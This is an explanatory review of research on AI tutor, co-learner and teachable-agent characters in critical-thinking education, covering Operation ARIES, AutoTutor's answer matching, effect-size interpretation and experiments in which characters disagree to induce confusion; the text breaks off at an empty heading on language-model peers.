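# AI characters as tutors and fellow learners in critical-thinking education

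## What is an AI character in a critical-thinking lesson, and what counts as reflection?

An AI character is a software agent that plays a role in conversation with a learner, often with a name and a face. Research papers usually call it a pedagogical agent. Some characters are animated figures with voices, while others are little more than a name above a chat window. Researchers have built them since the early 1990s, mostly for subjects such as mathematics, science and programming. Some designers now use them to teach critical thinking, which means judging claims, evidence and arguments well. They hope that talking with a character will lead students to examine their own reasoning, though students may also let the character reason for them. Much of the strongest evidence comes from mathematics, writing and general tutoring, and many experiments tested a plain chatbot with no role. Readers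 therefore need to check whether a study measured critical thinking and whether its software played a character.

### Tutor, co-learner and teachable agent

A tutor takes the teacher's role by questioning the student, giving hints and feedback, and deciding what comes next. Suppose a student writes that breakfast raises grades, because pupils who eat it score higher. The tutor might ask, "What else could differ between pupils who eat breakfast and pupils who skip it?" When the student suggests sleep, the tutor asks, "How would sleep produce the same pattern?" The student then works out, without being told, that pupils who go to bed early have time to eat and are also more alert in class. Teachers call this Socratic questioning: the tutor asks questions that make the learner clarify, justify and test a claim, and leaves the learner to supply the answer.

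A co-learner is a fellow student whose reasoning is often imperfect. A co-learner called Maya might wrongly defend the same claim: "I believe it. They asked 500 pupils, so it can't be luck." The student has to see that Maya has answered a different objection. A large sample makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out sleep.

A teachable agent is a fellow learner that the student has to teach. For example, a student might tell an agent called Leo that two things can go together without one causing the other. Leo replies, "Got it, so breakfast makes no difference to grades." That doesn't follow either, and the mistake exposes a gap in the student's explanation. The student then has to explain that the figures don't show whether breakfast affects grades.

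*Defining AI companions* (Chou, Chan and colleagues, 2025) traces the case for a fallible companion to a 1988 proposal by Chan and Baskin, who had in mind the companions with whom Chinese princes once studied. A student who disagrees with a teacher tends to move towards the teacher's view, but two students who disagree cannot defer to rank, so each has to defend a position and re-examine the reasons for it. Students who expect to teach also prepare more carefully, and a question they cannot answer shows them what they do not know.

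This argument depends on students treating the companion as an equal, and they may not. *A Scoping Review of Large Language Model-Based Pedagogical Agents* (Li and Zheng, 2026) reports that in one study, children sometimes put too much trust in the responses of PeerGPT, a language-model character that joined their group work.

Designers can also put a tutor and a co-learner in a three-way conversation with the student, called a trialogue. Operation ARIES, a game about scientific reasoning, used trialogues with scripted characters.

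### From scripts to language models

The early characters ran on rules and prepared dialogue, so their designers had to anticipate what students might do and decide how the character would respond. Chan's Integration-Kid (1991) gave first-year calculus students a simulated companion and an artificial teacher that occasionally stepped in. Students teach Betty's Brain, a well-known teachable agent, by drawing a concept map, a diagram of ideas and the links between them. *Chrysalis* (2025) places both systems in a line of work that long predates language models.

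With a language model, the designer describes the role in ordinary words and the model composes each reply. The character can respond to sentences that nobody foresaw, but the designer loses some control over its mistakes. A scripted Maya makes exactly the error her author wrote, whereas a language model told to play a novice tends to slide back towards expert answers. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a threat to the validity of such simulations, especially where designers rely on prompting alone. It is a serious fault in a critical-thinking lesson, because a co-learner that corrects itself too early does the reasoning that the student should be doing.

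Li and Zheng's review gives the broadest picture of what designers have built. They searched five databases for work from November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, to January 2025, and kept 52 studies out of 1,254 records. They sort the agents along four dimensions:

- **Who starts.** A reactive agent waits for the student to ask, whereas a proactive one watches the student's work and steps in.
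- **What it covers.** AnatomyGPT draws on anatomy, physiology and histology textbooks, while Kids Ask trains children to pose open-ended questions in any subject.
- **How many roles it has.** Iris is only a programming tutor. MAIC, an online course system, has a teacher, teaching assistants and fellow students.
- **What it connects to.** Some agents stand alone, and others can read the exercise or the student's code from a learning platform.

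The first dimension matters most for critical thinking. A student who finds the breakfast claim convincing has no reason to ask about it, so a reactive character may never help.

Li and Zheng's review describes designs but does not estimate how well they work. It defines pedagogical agents as virtual characters, yet it includes FreeText, a system that gives feedback on written answers, and CodeAid, where students choose a function such as "Explain Code" and get a response. Neither closely resembles a fellow student or a teacher. Li and Zheng also found that many of the systems had little grounding in theories of learning, and that few studies examined agents in real classrooms. Their search ended almost two years ago, so it misses characters built on the much stronger models of 2025 and 2026.

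### Critical thinking as skill and disposition

In *The Nature of Critical Thinking* (2011), the philosopher Robert Ennis defines critical thinking as "reasonable and reflective thinking focused on deciding what to believe or do" and lists the abilities and dispositions it involves. Some rival definitions cover only the appraisal of other people's arguments, while others include building one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Critical Thinking* treats these definitions as versions of one idea, careful thinking directed to a goal.

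The skill lets a student find the flaw in the breakfast claim, while the disposition makes the student look for it, even when the claim is welcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Critical Thinking* reports that when almost 8,000 American students took a test of each, their scores correlated only weakly. An AI character might therefore improve the skill without changing the disposition.

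Researchers measure the skill with several standard tests:

- the Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal, whose standard version is an hour of multiple-choice questions, as the University of Hong Kong's *Critical thinking assessment* notes
- the Cornell Critical Thinking Tests, in an easier Level X and a harder Level Z
- the California Critical Thinking Skills Test
- the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment
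- the Ennis-Weir test, in which students write an essay

Researchers usually measure the disposition to think critically with the California Critical Thinking Disposition Inventory, which asks students to agree or disagree with 75 statements. The inventory relies on self-report, and people can often guess which answer looks best or misjudge their own habits.

The skill tests have a different weakness. They cover many abilities, so they can miss what a student learns in a short lesson. Only four of the 52 items on Cornell Level Z deal with experimental design, so a student could learn a good deal about testing the breakfast claim and barely raise the total score. A researcher who writes a test to match the lesson will detect such learning more easily but can say less about critical thinking in general.

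Scholars disagree about whether there is a general critical-thinking skill to test. In 1981 the philosopher John McPeck argued that thinking is always about something, so schools cannot usefully teach it as a separate subject. Critics replied that writing is always about something too, yet schools teach general writing skills. They could also point to abilities that apply across subjects, such as noticing when someone has confused a necessary condition with a sufficient one. These objections refute McPeck's strongest claim, that general thinking skills are impossible by definition.

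The weaker claim that people who reason well in one field often fail to do so in another is harder to dismiss. The educational psychologist Paul Kirschner holds that critical thinking has to be analysed within particular subjects. 张 (2026) reported his view in *AI会削弱学生批判性思维？*, an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* that draws on one in *Nature*. Students may distinguish correlation from causation in class and still fail to notice when someone confuses them elsewhere.

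Both camps accept that good judgement needs knowledge of the topic. To think of sleep as a rival explanation, a student has to know something about sleep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2015 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) of teaching methods by Abrami and colleagues. Lessons that combined separate instruction in critical thinking with practice inside a subject did best, but the advantage was small enough to be due to chance. Dialogue and mentoring each made teaching more effective. An AI character is supposed to provide both, but a benefit from dialogue in general does not show that dialogue with software has the same effect. The dispute also suggests a way to test any lesson on breakfast and grades, by checking whether students spot the same flaw in a claim about vitamins and heart disease.

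### Reflection, self-regulation and engagement

Reflection is examining one's own reasoning, including its assumptions and faults, in a way that can change it. The term overlaps with critical thinking because the philosopher John Dewey, who popularised both ideas in education, mostly called critical thinking "reflective thinking". It is still useful to distinguish them, because a student can take apart a newspaper's argument about breakfast without examining their own reasoning. The student begins to reflect when they think, "I accepted this because my parents always say it, and I would have asked for better evidence for the opposite claim."

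Self-regulation is planning, monitoring and adjusting one's own learning. A student who sets aside ten minutes to check an answer, notices that time is short and skips to the hardest part is regulating well, but may still hold the same bad argument at the end. *Training Teachers for Self-Regulated Learning* explains the standard model, by the psychologist Barry Zimmerman, as a cycle of forethought, performance and self-reflection. The name of the last phase can be confusing, because a student can evaluate how a task went and sensibly conclude "I should start earlier next time" without questioning any assumptions. Merkebu, Veen and colleagues (2024), in *The case for metacognitive reflection*, similarly distinguish questioning one's thinking from monitoring or controlling it, and they concede that researchers often blur the two.

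Engagement is how much learners take part. Researchers may measure it by time, turns, words, interest or the kind of thinking learners do. The simple counts are the easiest to collect, but they are the poorest measures of reflection. A student who sends Maya forty messages that all repeat the first one would score higher on these counts than a student who reads a single question, stops typing for two minutes and gives up a belief.

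Researchers also disagree about what counts as reflection, and *Factors confounding the assessment of reflection* found that this makes studies of it hard to compare. Some studies use graded scales that run from plain description, which does not count as reflective, to a changed understanding.

### Scaffold or substitute

A character can prompt reflection because it makes a student put reasons into words. A half-formed belief is hard to inspect, but once the student says "they score higher because they eat", a tutor can question the claim, a co-learner can contradict it, or a teachable agent can misapply it. Each response gives the student a problem in their reasoning to work through. Such help is a scaffold, which is by definition temporary support that lets learners do what they could not yet do alone. Chou and colleagues describe support that starts strong and fades as the student improves.

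The same software can remove the need to reason. If a student asks whether the breakfast claim holds up, an ordinary chatbot will list sleep, family income and parental support within seconds. The student reads the list and agrees with it without practising any reasoning. Cognitive offloading means letting a tool do mental work that a person would otherwise do. It is often harmless, as when a student who is learning to argue leaves the spelling to the computer. It becomes overreliance when the student's own learning or judgement suffers.

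Vendrell and Johnston, in *Scaffolding critical thinking with generative AI*, add that students may mistake fluent prose for sound knowledge and so skip checking it. They recommend that students alternate between working with the AI and working without it. Their conceptual paper proposes principles and reports no experiment of its own.

Socratic questioning does not remove the risk that an AI tutor will do the student's thinking. If the tutor always asks what else could explain the figures, the student practises answering that question but never has to think of it. Outside the lesson, the student will have to raise it without a prompt. A tutor that does not reduce its prompting over time may therefore take over the most important part of critical thinking, even though the lesson transcripts would still look excellent.

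### Unassisted tests and effect sizes

Performance with help is what a student produces while the AI is available, and an unassisted test measures what the student can do without it. The two can move in opposite directions. Hürriyet Daily News' *OECD warns AI boosts grades but not lasting learning* describes a field study of about 1,000 high school students in Türkiye in which a general-purpose AI raised performance on mathematics exercises by 48 percent. Worlddidac's *OECD Digital Education Outlook 2026* adds that students did 17 percent worse once they lost access. The study concerned mathematics and a chatbot, so it is only a warning for critical-thinking lessons.

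Many studies do not say whether they measured students' performance with or without AI help. Deng and colleagues pooled experiments on ChatGPT and found higher performance among students who used it. *The Wrong Test* (2026) reports that, of the 51 studies behind that estimate, nine let students use ChatGPT in the assessment itself, 33 did not report whether they could, and only nine clearly ruled it out.

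To compare results from different tests, researchers convert them into an effect size, here Hedges' g. It is the difference between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation (the typical spread of scores within the groups), with a small correction for sample size. Suppose students who worked with an AI character average 64 points on an unassisted test, a comparison group averages 60, and the standard deviation is 10 in both groups:

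(64 − 60) / 10 = 0.4

With 30 students in each group, the correction multiplies this by about 0.987, which gives a g of 0.39. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student in the AI group did better than about 65 percent of the comparison group.

The estimate is imprecise at that sample size. Its 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −0.1 to 0.9, so the character might have had no effect. With 200 students in each group, the interval narrows to roughly 0.2 to 0.6.

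How to interpret the effect size also depends on what the comparison group did. If those students had no lesson, a g of 0.4 may show only that some teaching works better than none. An active control group gets another form of teaching or another chatbot. To attribute the effect to the character itself, a researcher needs an active control group that uses the same language model and material without the character role.

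## How did a scripted tutor and a scripted fellow student teach scientific reasoning?

Operation ARIES (Acquiring Research Investigative and Evaluative Skills) was a computer game in which students learned to recognise bad research by talking with animated characters, mainly a tutor called Dr. Quinn and a fellow student called Glass. Keith Millis of Northern Illinois University led the project. He worked with Diane Halpern, the psychologist who developed the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, and Arthur Graesser of the University of Memphis, whose group had already built a conversational tutor called AutoTutor. The Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education, funded the work with almost $2 million over four years (IES, 2007).

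In the game's story, aliens called Fuaths publish faulty studies to confuse humans about science, and the player has to catch them. Halpern, Millis and Graesser (2010) aimed for durable learning that transfers across academic subjects. Pearson's commercial version, *Operation ARA* (2012), came with two forms of a critical-thinking test so that teachers could test students before and after the game.

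Judging research, as the breakfast claim requires, is an important part of critical thinking, though only one part. ARIES is therefore more directly relevant than the many studies of mathematics tutors. It also used real characters with roles, although its experiments seldom separated the characters' effects from those of the rest of the game.

### Three modules, from textbook to interrogation

The first module taught the concepts. *Operation ARIES!* (Forsyth, Graesser and colleagues, 2013) reports that students spent ten to twelve hours on an e-book with 21 short chapters on topics such as control groups, random assignment, sample size, experimenter bias and causal claims. Each chapter defined a concept, explained why it matters and gave an example. The student then answered six multiple-choice questions, two on each of these three parts, and had to reread the chapter after any mistake.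 Three trialogues followed, one for each part.

In the second module, which took eight to ten hours, students applied the concepts to descriptions of flawed studies. Timmins (2012) reprints one of these descriptions in *The Effects of a Serious Game on Learning*. A neurologist recruits 49 people who want a better memory. He gives a pill to the 24 with the lowest recall scores and a placebo to the 25 with the highest. Three weeks later only the pill group has improved, and he wants to put the pill on the market right away.

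The answer key lists three flaws: no random assignment, subject bias and premature generalisation. A student who remembers the chapter on random assignment can see why the first one is so damaging. People who score unusually badly on one test tend to do better on the next, so the pill group might have improved on sugar. The student took turns at naming flaws with a rival character called Tracy, winning points for correct answers and losing them for wrong ones. Kill Screen's *New game teaches scientific reasoning* compares the contest to the quiz show *Jeopardy!*

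The third module took another eight to ten hours and gave the student much less information. In their slide presentation *Operation ARIES!*, Graesser and Butler explain that the student saw only an abstract, a headline or an advertisement, and had to question the scientists, some of whom might be aliens, to find out whether the research behind it was flawed. For example, a headline about a memory pill leaves out how the researcher formed the groups. The student had to know from the first module that this matters, remember from the second how it goes wrong, and then think to ask about it.

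This order addresses a weakness of Socratic tutors, whose students may only ever practise answering questions. The characters asked nearly all the questions in the first module, but by the third the student had to ask them, which is much closer to what someone reading the news has to do.

### How the characters decided what to say

The trialogues used AutoTutor's method. For each question, an author wrote an expected answer of about one sentence, which the developers call an expectation, as well as likely misconceptions and all the characters' lines. The program then prompted the student to state the expected answer.

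Suppose a school gives every pupil breakfast for a term, sees grades rise and credits the breakfast. Dr. Quinn asks why the school needed a control group. The expected answer might be "A control group shows whether grades would have risen without the breakfast." The student types, "To make it a fair test."

The program compares this reply with the expected answer. It first looks for three to five important words or their variants, using search patterns that would accept "comparison group" for "control group". It also weighs the words that the two texts share, with an adjustment for how common each word is. Finally it uses latent semantic analysis, a statistical technique that turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers based on which words tend to occur together in a large body of writing. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

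similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A value near 1 means the texts use words from similar contexts, and a value near 0 means they have little in common. The program combines what the student has written over several turns and accepts the answer once the overall match reaches 0.51. Forsyth and colleagues report that its similarity ratings did not differ significantly from those of human raters.

"A fair test" is too vague and scores 0.2 (the scores in this example are invented). Dr. Quinn responds with a pump, a request for more that gives no hint: "Can you add anything to that?" The student writes, "Grades might have gone up anyway." This captures the main point but doesn't mention a comparison, so the match reaches only 0.4.

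Glass then gives a hint, a broad question that points towards the missing idea: "What about pupils who didn't get breakfast?" The student replies, "I'm not sure what they'd tell you," so the program moves to a prompt, which asks for a particular word or phrase: "We could compare the breakfast pupils with pupils who got none. What do we call that second group?" The student types "the control group", the match score passes 0.51, and Dr. Quinn confirms the answer before Glass sums up.

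If the prompt had failed too, the program would have made an assertion, telling the student the answer. The sequence runs from pump to hint to prompt to assertion, and each step leaves the student less to do. The program handled misconceptions separately. It would have corrected a student who wrote that a control group is there to make the sample bigger.

Forsyth and colleagues print a real conversation that shows the method's weakness. The topic was operational definitions, which state exactly how a study measures something. The expected answer was that they allow all researchers to recognise, measure and understand a variable reliably. Most teachers would accept the student's first reply, which already covered reliable measurement and use by other researchers, but the program answered "OK" and asked for more. When the student wrote a longer version, Glass replied, "That is not clear to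 me." After another hint and two prompts, the student's answers had shrunk to "measure a variable" and then to "reliable", and only the last received a "Great!" from Dr. Quinn.

The program could therefore mistake a good explanation for a poor one and move a student from explaining to filling in blanks. In the same transcript, Glass was a limited fellow student, offering no theory of its own and defending no mistake. Its confusion served to deliver AutoTutor's hints and prompts in a friendlier voice, although researchers later used similar three-way conversations to stage disagreements between the two characters.

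### Watching, being tutored or teaching

The multiple-choice questions also decided the student's role in each trialogue. The program rated the student's mastery of each part of the chapter as low, medium or high, and chose accordingly:

- With low mastery, the student watched Dr. Quinn teach Glass why the breakfast study needed a control group, and answered an occasional yes-or-no question to show that they were paying attention.
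- With medium mastery, the student was the one being tutored, as in the example above, and Glass joined in from time to time.
- With high mastery, the student had to teach Glass, who might begin by saying that the rise in grades looked like proof enough.

The reasoning is sensible, because a student who knows almost nothing about control groups can contribute little to a conversation about them, and one who knows a lot may learn more from having to explain them. The roles could change from one part of a chapter to the next, so a student might teach Glass the definition and then be tutored on the example. However, the program chose the role for each part from only two questions, so a lucky guess could put a student in the wrong one. In the trial that Forsyth and colleagues analysed, students taught Glass or were tutored themselves, rather than just watching, in more than 90 percent of conversations.

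The students who taught Glass had already done well on the questions, so better results at the end would be weak evidence that teaching a character works better than being tutored by one. A fair comparison would require assigning the roles at random. The grant plan that IES published included three experiments: one on teaching a character, one on whether the character's level of knowledge matters, and one on whether students need the full dialogue.

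### What students learned

Early evidence came from *Learning gains for core concepts in a serious game on scientific reasoning* (Forsyth, Pavlik and colleagues, 2012), in which 46 college students took a test, played all three modules of the game and took another test. The researchers analysed 11 of the game's 21 concepts. For each one, they examined whether learning was associated with telling right from wrong answers, producing explanations in one's own words, or time spent. The pattern differed between concepts, so a teacher could not expect encouraging any one behaviour to help with all of them.

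Without a comparison group, this design cannot show that the game caused any gains. This is a serious problem because the 46 students in the 2013 paper, who were probably the same people, were taking research methods courses during the semester in which they played the game for two hours a week. They might have learned a good deal about control groups from their lecturers.

In *Didactic galactic*, Forsyth, Graesser and colleagues (2013) ran a stronger test with 81 undergraduates in four conditions that varied which training modules they completed. One module taught the concepts as facts and the other taught students to apply them. Students answered multiple-choice, short-answer and case-based questions before and after the training. The conditions led to different gains on two of the three question types. In *Predicting Learning*, the dissertation that includes this experiment, Forsyth (2014)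 concludes that the modules taught different kinds of knowledge, some shallow and some deep. This supports the decision to build the game in stages. But each condition had only about 20 students, and a comparison between two groups of that size will usually miss any effect much smaller than 0.9 standard deviations.

Two later experiments with Operation ARA give clearer evidence that the conversations helped students learn. University students learned from playing the game, and reading the e-book together with the trialogues produced the largest gains. The developers concluded that deep learning probably needs a lot of effort and carefully targeted teaching, which some serious games may not provide. The results support the dialogue more than the aliens and points, but they don't show what Glass contributed, because every trialogue included both characters.

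The experiment closest to a test of the characters is a small one. For an undergraduate honours thesis that Millis supervised, Timmins randomly assigned 32 psychology students to the second module or to a plain program with the same 18 cases. The plain program gave feedback but had no characters, points or competition. Before and after the training, students wrote down the flaws they saw in three cases, and their score was the share of real flaws they found minus the share of absent flaws they wrongly reported. For example, the thesis lists 11 possible flaws, of which the memory-pill study has three. A student who found two of the three and wrongly reported one of the other eight would score

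2/3 − 1/8 ≈ 0.54

A student who reported every possible flaw would score zero. The score is a good measure of critical thinking about research because it penalises indiscriminate suspicion as well as credulity.

The game group rose from 0.09 to 0.43 and the plain group from 0.07 to 0.32. The final difference corresponds to a g of about 0.7, but with 16 students in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 0 to 1.4. Timmins called the advantage significant on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, but it would not have been significant on the usual two-tailed test. The game also added points, a contest and extra dialogue, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the characters.

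Another problem with the test is that its memory-pill case also appears, lightly reworded, among the training cases. Students may therefore have already received feedback on its flaws before the final test. Both groups had this advantage, so it did not necessarily favour the game, but it makes the improvement over time look more general than it was.

Graesser, Hu and colleagues report in *Intelligent Tutoring Systems, Serious Games, and the Generalized Intelligent Framework for Tutoring* effects of 0.6 to 2.0 standard deviations for tutoring systems across a group of topics that includes scientific reasoning. They also warn that researchers who write their own tests risk fitting the tutor to the test. The standard critical-thinking tests avoid that risk but are too broad to measure much of what ARIES taught.

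A larger study examined how students learned from the game rather than whether it beat an alternative. Forsyth, Graesser and Millis (2020), in *Predicting Learning in a Multi-component Serious Game*, tested 192 college students before and after they played Operation ARA, which by then covered 11 topics. Interacting more with the program mattered most in the parts that taught shallow knowledge. In the parts that taught deeper knowledge, producing answers and telling good ones from bad mattered more. In some parts, students who produced more seemed to become worse at judging answers. A student who has just learned about research flaws may start to see them everywhere, and a tutor that rewards long answers could make this worse.

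All these tests asked students about research methods or told them to look for flaws. They measured a skill soon after training, but didn't measure reflection or whether students would later doubt a headline they wanted to believe.

### How students felt

Forsyth and colleagues' 2013 study of *Operation ARIES!* examined students' feelings rather than how much they learned. Students in the first module worked in pairs, with one typing and the other watching, and swapped places after each chapter. Both then rated the story, the conversations and their own learning on a seven-point scale. The researchers combined the ratings into measures of positive feeling, negative feeling and perceived learning. Because some students dropped out or missed sessions, the researchers could analyse only 35 of the 46 students and 523 of the 967 sets of ratings.

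Students who wrote more words reported more positive feelings (a correlation of 0.23), and those whose first answers were closer to the expected answer reported fewer negative feelings (a correlation of −0.29). After the researchers accounted for differences between students and chapters, each measure explained less than 2 percent of the variation. Nothing in the logs reliably predicted how much students thought they had learned.

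Poor matches went with bad moods, possibly because a low match brought more pumps and more confusion from Glass, sometimes after a good answer. But the study had no control group, and bored students may have written worse answers. The number of words was almost unrelated to the quality of the match, so a student who wrote a lot had not necessarily understood.

Students in Timmins's experiment liked the characters less than the designers had hoped. Those who played the game found it somewhat more interesting than the plain version but also more frustrating, with average frustration ratings of 3.0 and 2.0, and they reported no more motivation or enjoyment. In a discussion afterwards, they complained about robotic voices and about waiting while the rival's text moved slowly across the screen. The second module's keyword matching probably annoyed them too. If the answer was subject bias and a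 student wrote "participants were impartial", presumably meaning that they were biased, the student would see "No Match!" and lose 30 points.

### What language models have changed

Language models have largely removed this last problem. A current model can usually tell what the student who mentioned impartial participants meant, and can ask if the meaning is unclear. It can also recognise a good answer that no author expected. For example, a student might object that grades at the breakfast school rise every spring because pupils revise for exams. This is a strong objection, but the scripted program could have scored it poorly because it shares few words with a sentence about control groups.

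Building the characters has become far easier too. Graesser and colleagues quote estimates of about $10 million for a sophisticated tutoring system and $100 million for an online serious game with thousands of users, figures they think are accurate within a factor of ten. ARIES cost less, but its makers still had to write expected answers, misconceptions and the characters' lines for 21 topics, and such work usually needed experts in the subject, teaching and computer science. Today a teacher can describe Dr. Quinn and Glass in a page of instructions and try them the same afternoon.

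In exchange, the designer gives up some of the control the script provided. AutoTutor stated the explanation only after the pump, the hint and the prompt had failed. A language model has no such sequence unless the designer supplies one, and even then it may not follow it. It may also accept a fluent answer that misses the point. A model playing Glass may, like other simulated novices, stop acting confused too soon.

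Designers can combine the two approaches by keeping the written expectations and the fixed order of help, and using the language model to judge the student's answer and phrase the reply. Such a tutor would have accepted the first answer about operational definitions and moved on. The ARIES trials don't show whether its students would learn more than those who talked with the scripted Dr. Quinn, because the tutor they tested seldom accepted correct answers.

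## Do students think harder when the characters disagree?

In the ARIES trialogues, Glass mostly delivered hints, so students rarely had to choose between two opinions. Members of the same research group later had the tutor and the fellow student contradict each other, hoping that confused students would reason for themselves. This confused some students, but the contradictions alone did not reliably improve test results. Confused students sometimes did better, though possibly for other reasons.

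### Why confusion might help

In *Confusion*, D'Mello and Graesser (2014) build on the psychologist Jean Piaget's idea that people try to fit new information into what they already believe. When the two clash, people enter a state called cognitive disequilibrium, which they feel as confusion. Suppose a student thinks the breakfast study must be sound because it covered 500 pupils, and a character calls it worthless. The student sees that the two views can't both be right, stops to go over the reasons, and either drops the belief or finds a better defence of it. The student learns from this extra thinking rather than from the confusion itself, and only if the thinking helps resolve the confusion.

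This can go wrong early, because people often ignore a contradiction or dismiss one side without considering it. It can also go wrong late. When D'Mello and Graesser studied people using AutoTutor, they saw them move back and forth between engagement and confusion, but also slide from confusion into frustration and then boredom. They therefore propose a "zone of optimal confusion". If s is the severity of the clash and d is how long the confusion lasts, the student is in the zone when

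Tₐ ≤ s < T_b and Dₐ < d < D_b

The student notices no problem below Tₐ and is bewildered at T_b or above. If confusion lasts less than Dₐ, the student has turned to something else, and if it lasts as long as D_b, it may become frustration. D'Mello and Graesser had not estimated any of these four values, which probably depend on the student and the task, so a designer can't use the model to decide how hard a character should push.

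The early evidence was correlational. Observers recorded the emotions of 34 AutoTutor users every five minutes, and confusion was the only emotion that predicted how much the users learned. But people who try harder might both get confused more often and learn more, so researchers had to induce confusion to test whether it helps.

### A staged argument about a diet pill

D'Mello, Lehman and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Confusion can be beneficial for learning*, which reports two experiments from a series of three. Students discussed research studies, many of them flawed, with a tutor called Dr. Williams and a fellow student called Chris.

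*Interventions to Regulate Confusion during Learning* (Lehman, 2014), a dissertation that continued this work, includes one such conversation, about a study in which people who took a diet pill called Pounds Off lost ten pounds in a month, while a control group that took nothing lost no weight. Dr. Williams says the two groups were too different. Chris disagrees, saying they differed only in the pill. Dr. Williams then asks the student whether the control group was appropriate, and the student has to choose before anyone explains the answer. The right answer is that the control group should have taken a pill too, one unrelated to dieting. People who believe they are taking a diet pill may behave differently whether or not it works.

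The researchers varied which character was right:

- Both characters gave the correct opinion, which served as the control condition.
- The tutor was right and the fellow student was wrong.
- The fellow student was right and the tutor was wrong.
- Both characters gave the same wrong opinion.

The researchers asked students to report their confusion, either during the session or afterwards while watching recordings of their own faces and screens. They also examined students' answers, which were more informative because students were reluctant to admit that they were confused.

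Each question had two options, so guessing would give 50 percent correct. *Impact of Agent Role on Confusion Induction and Learning* (Lehman and Graesser, 2014) reports that students generally scored above 50 percent when both characters were right, close to it when they disagreed, and below it when both were wrong. Confused students would score near 50 percent, but so would a class in which half the students always trusted the tutor and half always trusted Chris, even if no one was confused.

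The contradictions improved learning only when they confused students. Confused students learned substantially more than they did when the characters agreed, as measured by both multiple-choice questions and tests that asked them to find flaws in new studies.

This doesn't prove that confusion caused the gain, because the researchers controlled which students heard a contradiction but not which ones became confused. A student confused by a contradiction has at least been paying attention. In the control condition, both characters had just given the right answer, so a student who was still confused may not have followed the material at all. Lehman suggests that this confusion may be closer to the hopeless kind. Comparing confused students across conditions may therefore mean comparing attentive students with lost ones.

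### Two fellow students who disagree

Lehman and Graesser repeated the experiment with 32 undergraduates and two student characters, Mary and Chris. Each undergraduate had one conversation in each condition. The questions became more specific during each conversation, from whether the undergraduate would recommend the diet pill to a friend to whether the control group should have taken a pill. The undergraduates then read an explanatory text, and after all four conversations they looked for flaws in new studies.

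Some of these studies differed only on the surface from the ones discussed, for example by replacing the diet pill with another product. Researchers call this near transfer. In far transfer, the structure of the study changes as well.

Lehman and Graesser split the conversations at the median by how confused the students were. The table shows how often students found the flaw on the near-transfer test.

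| What the characters said | Less confused | More confused |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 57% | 27% |
| Mary right, Chris wrong | 53% | 65% |
| Chris right, Mary wrong | 47% | 60% |
| Both wrong | 50% | 22% |

When students were more confused, they did far better after hearing a disagreement than after hearing two correct opinions (the control condition). But less confused students in the control condition found 57 percent of the flaws, almost as many as confused students who heard a disagreement. Much of the apparent benefit comes from the very low score of confused students in the control condition, which, judging from the percentages, is based on only 3 correct answers out of 11.

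With the two columns combined, students found about 47 percent of the flaws when both characters had been right, 59 and 53 percent after the two kinds of disagreement, and 34 percent when both had been wrong. These differences were not statistically significant.

The test of whether confusion changed the effect of the contradictions gave a p-value of 0.067. A p-value is the probability of a pattern at least this strong if there were no real effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The standard calculation appears to give about 0.13, twice the reported figure. The experiment found no effect on far transfer. With so few students, it might have missed a real benefit, but it gives weak support for one.

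### Helping students resolve their confusion

If students learn by resolving their confusion, helping them resolve it should make contradictions more useful. Lehman tested this with 208 undergraduates, most of whom had never taken a course in research methods. Each had six conversations with Chris and the tutor, Dr. Williams. Both characters were right in two conversations, only Dr. Williams was right in two, and only Chris was right in two.

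Dr. Williams asked students whether a classmate would be confused, since students may see their own confusion as a sign of failure. Students said yes in 61 percent of conversations without a contradiction and in 70 percent of those with one. Most of the confusion therefore seems to have come from the material rather than from the staged argument.

After students chose a side, Lehman randomly assigned them one of four kinds of help. One group had to write an argument to convince a character who disagreed with them. ("You need to prove to me that you're right about this study.") A second group read a text of about 360 words on the concept, a third wrote the argument and then read the text, and a fourth had the text in front of them while they wrote. Afterwards all students took near- and far-transfer tests and answered multiple-choice questions about how to design a study. The table gives the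 average percentage correct across the three kinds of conversation.

| Help after the disagreement | Near transfer | Far transfer | Designing a study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an argument | 32% | 28% | 26% |
| Read a text | 34% | 34% | 33% |
| Write, then read | 38% | 29% | 25% |
| Write while reading | 46% | 40% | 37% |

Students who wrote while reading generally did best, although on the far-transfer test they did not clearly beat those who only read. Writing an argument without the text seems to have achieved little. Students who only wrote got 26 percent of the four-option design questions right, and guessing would give 25 percent. A student who doesn't know what a control group is for cannot work it out just by defending an opinion.

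The contradictions themselves again made no significant difference on any test. On far transfer, for example, students found about 30 percent of the flaws for topics where the characters had agreed, and 34 and 36 percent for topics where they had disagreed. Writing while reading also helped when the characters had agreed, so much of its benefit probably came from the task rather than the characters' earlier argument.

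Students reported confusion at first in 823 conversations, and they no longer reported it after the help in only 422, or about half. Even this may overstate how much they understood, because when Dr. Williams next asked them to apply the concept to a new situation, the groups answered correctly only 14 to 19 percent of the time. The printed example of this question has four options, so the students did worse than guessing would predict. Some may have stopped feeling confused because they had settled on a wrong answer.

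In another experiment, with 180 undergraduates, Lehman tried to encourage confused students to keep going. Dr. Williams told all the students that they could succeed if they kept working. She also told some of them that the material was hard, that she had explained it badly, or that confusion is a good thing when learning. Everyone then wrote an argument while reading the text. The messages made no significant overall difference on any test.

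This experiment also produced a result that counts against staged disagreements. Students answered 35 percent of the design questions correctly on topics where the characters had agreed, but only 28 and 24 percent where they had disagreed. The transfer tests showed no difference. Students who spent longer reading and writing did somewhat better on all three tests, but Lehman did not assign them to work longer, and they may have been more able or more motivated from the start.

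These experiments studied critical thinking about research, using real characters. Characters took part in every condition, so the experiments are a fair test of disagreement but not of whether students need characters at all. Students took all the tests in the same session as the lesson, so nobody knows whether any benefit lasted.

### Language-model peers that argue back

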